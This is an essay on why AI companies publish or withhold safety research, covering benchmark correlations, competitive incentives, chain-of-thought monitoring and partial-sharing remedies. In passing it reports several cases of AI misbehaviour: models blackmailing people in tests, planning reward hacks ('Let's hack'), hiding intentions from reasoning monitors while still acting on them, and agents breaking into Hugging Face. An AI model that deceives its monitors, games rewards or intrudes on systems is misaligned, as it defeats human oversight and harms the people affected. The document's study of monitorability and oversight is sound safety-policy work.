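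Later studies found that the overlap between safety and capability depends on what a benchmark measures. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general ability and its tendency to behave safely. It measured general ability with LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes, which Ren and colleagues had treated as an alignment benchmark. The two teams disagreed about whether pleasing users counts as safety or capability, and training from human feedback gives some support to both views.

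Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and decide whether they were unsafe. Accuracy across both safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models, so results from a small group of models can be badly misleading. R-Judge's main score was also unreliable, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

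Wang and colleagues also found that more knowledgeable models were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Ren and colleagues had similarly suggested that more capable models know better what is right but are not more likely to act on it. If so, research on how models behave should be easier to share than research on what they know.

However, research can be commercially valuable without making a model more capable. Research on refusals, for example, can fail the condition of low differentiation even if it adds nothing to a model's knowledge.

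### Why rivals might share safety work anyway

Some people expect AI companies to share safety research but keep capabilities research private, because one company's capabilities failures help its rivals, while its safety failures can hurt them. If a company's chatbot can't solve a customer's problem, the customer tries a rival's. If the chatbot blackmails a customer, rivals may find it hard to prove that their own chatbots are any safer, because such incidents are rare, and the customer may give up on AI altogether. A company can therefore gain by helping a rival avoid disasters. By the same reasoning, each company will spend too little on safety, since much of the benefit goes to its rivals.

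This is probably right about rare disasters, but less so about everyday behaviour. Customers can easily see when one model refuses a request that another fulfils, and they will change supplier over it. A safety failure can also damage one company more than the others. According to a commenter on the closed-door research essay, newspapers vilified Claude after Anthropic reported that it had blackmailed people in tests, although Anthropic was the company publishing such research.

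Developers of self-driving cars have treated safety as a competitive advantage. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the industry in 2025 and found that they regarded safety knowledge as private. One interviewee called data "the new gold". Interviewees also feared that the way a company collected and labelled its crash data would reveal how it built its models. Self-driving cars have a narrower purpose than chatbots, and buyers already care a great deal about whether they crash. AI companies may start to behave the same way if their customers become more worried about safety.

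Customers are less likely to reward a company for reducing the risk of a global catastrophe, because each customer would bear only a tiny share of the harm and might bear it whichever supplier it chose. A company therefore has little commercial reason to do research that reduces this risk, or to keep such research secret.

Researchers at rival companies do co-operate on safety research. A group of 41 people, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, published a joint statement in July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Writing in a personal capacity, they urged developers to preserve the ability to monitor models' written reasoning, to measure it and to consider it when deciding whether to release a model.

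The statement did not require any company to reveal its training recipe, because it concerned a property that models from several companies had in common. OpenAI later released most of the datasets from its own tests of this property, along with some code (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Other companies can use these tests without learning how OpenAI trained the models it tested.

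### Why companies withhold it

Outsiders know little about how much safety research companies keep private. The closed-door research essay relies mostly on conversations and public comments by current and former staff, and their accounts differ. Calvin French-Owen, who had left OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that most of its safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company published most of its work on the most serious risks, but thought his experience might not be typical. Another former employee, Steven Adler, recalled resistance when he tried to publish research that drew attention to those risks.

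Companies may lack the time to publish, since a publishable paper takes far more work than an internal memo. Two researchers at Anthropic said that teams there are largely free to publish but weigh a paper's value against the effort and the possible harm. Some research would help attackers, and an alarming early result might turn out to be wrong.

Other reasons for not publishing serve the company more than the public. A safety method may make a product more useful, or let a company claim to be the only safe choice. If a method works but costs too much to use, publishing it invites critics to ask why the company does not use it. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said papers that described a problem without a solution were much harder to publish. Former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had become wary of papers that might make its Gemini models look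 worse than a rival's.

The essay also reports that safety breakthroughs tend to spread informally between companies. If so, secrecy probably harms the leading American companies less than it harms universities and developers elsewhere, whose staff don't mix with theirs.

### The example of hidden reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Most use the transformer design, in which each word passes through a fixed number of layers. To use a late layer's result in an early layer, the model has to write it down and read it back. Difficult problems need many steps in sequence, so the model has to write out at least some of its working. Korbak and colleagues note that when models planned to cheat, this text often showed it, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

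OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage, and that reasoning would have been useful to its rivals. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Such text is useful for distillation, so publishing a model's full reasoning would help rivals reproduce its capabilities.

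But companies also have a safety reason for hiding a model's reasoning. If users could read it, some of it would embarrass the company, which would be tempted to train the model to reason more politely. Earlier research had found that when developers penalize bad intentions in the reasoning, a model may hide the intentions and still act on them. Korbak and colleagues therefore made no recommendation about showing reasoning to users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) went further and declined to recommend public disclosure, so that developers would not feel pressure to make the reasoning more presentable.

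This argument is sound, but it is convenient for companies that would have hidden the reasoning anyway. It also applies only to making the reasoning public, because an independent evaluator who reads it privately doesn't put that pressure on the company.

Hiding the reasoning did not protect it from accidental training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, warns that later models could learn to disguise their reasoning if developers train them on text from the affected models. OpenAI, which Redwood praised for apparently avoiding the mistake, has disclosed similar accidents, in which its automatic graders scored the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear sign that the reasoning had become harder to monitor, though it could not rule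 out subtler effects.

Accidents like these are well suited to sharing. A company that hears about one can check its own systems, as an airline does after another airline's near miss, and it learns only that a grader had access to text it should not have had.

Architecture is harder to share. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that Astra could do many more tasks without writing anything down. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had used a "looped" design, which lets a model repeat its internal steps before producing a word, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind also said its newest model was harder to monitor than its predecessors, though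 its reasoning remained readable and informative.

The Frontier Model Forum recommended in January that developers prefer designs that need written reasoning, but only "all else equal", so a member could trade some monitorability for greater capability without breaking that norm. Each company may hesitate to give up capability for monitorability unless it knows that its rivals are doing the same. To reassure its rivals, a company might have to reveal part of its model's design, which is among the things it most wants to keep private.

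OpenAI has said that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face if it had been running at the time.

### Sharing part of the work

Companies do not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table compares three partial remedies.

| Remedy | Suits | What a rival could still gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
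| Publish findings without training details | Warnings and failed approaches | A hint about where to look | Others cannot fully check or repeat the work |
| Share with vetted recipients | Reasoning text and findings about unreleased models | Little, if no recipient works for a competitor | The public must trust the recipients |
| Release after a delay | General alignment methods | An older method | Rivals may release models without it in the meantime |

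Publishing findings without training details works best when the finding is a warning. Advice not to let a grader read the model's reasoning is useful even from a company that keeps its own grader secret. OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra, for example, reported the loss of monitorability without describing the architecture. A positive result is harder to use, because if a company reports that it has eliminated reward hacking without explaining how, its rivals learn only that it is possible.

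Outsiders need comparable figures even for warnings. Davies and Bearman propose that companies regularly report on five things: whether outsiders can see a model's reasoning and relevant facts about its design, how readable the reasoning is, how accurately it reflects what the model computed, how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses, and how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone. They reviewed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. No company had reported all five, but at least one had reported each of them. Most of the figures came from private tests, so nobody could compare the companies fairly.

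**Sharing with vetted recipients** suits reasoning text best. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified third parties the raw text and enough about the model's architecture to check whether the model still needs to reason in writing. METR has already examined the reasoning of the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident. Universities could do similar work under confidentiality agreements, and could separate details that are safe to pass on from those that would help competitors. This approach depends on the recipients having no model of their own to improve. It helps other developers less, since they may need the method itself rather than an evaluator's opinion of it.

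**Delayed release** suits general alignment methods, because a method gives a company less of an advantage once rivals have had time to find it themselves. Google DeepMind reportedly holds some papers for six months, though seemingly for commercial reasons. Rivals may release several models in that time without the method. A company could shorten the delay by publishing when it releases the model that uses the method. By then its customers would have the benefit, and its rivals could begin to catch up.

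A company that discovers a serious flaw could use all three remedies by warning its rivals immediately, showing the evidence to an evaluator, and publishing the repair later. It would have to volunteer, because nobody outside the company would know the research existed. The closed-door research essay suggests letting auditors inspect companies' unpublished safety work, or offering tax breaks to companies that lose money by publishing. It also considers a law requiring publication, but warns that companies might respond by doing less safety research or by calling it capabilities research. A regulator would have trouble disproving that label for work such as training from human feedback or fixing reward hacking.
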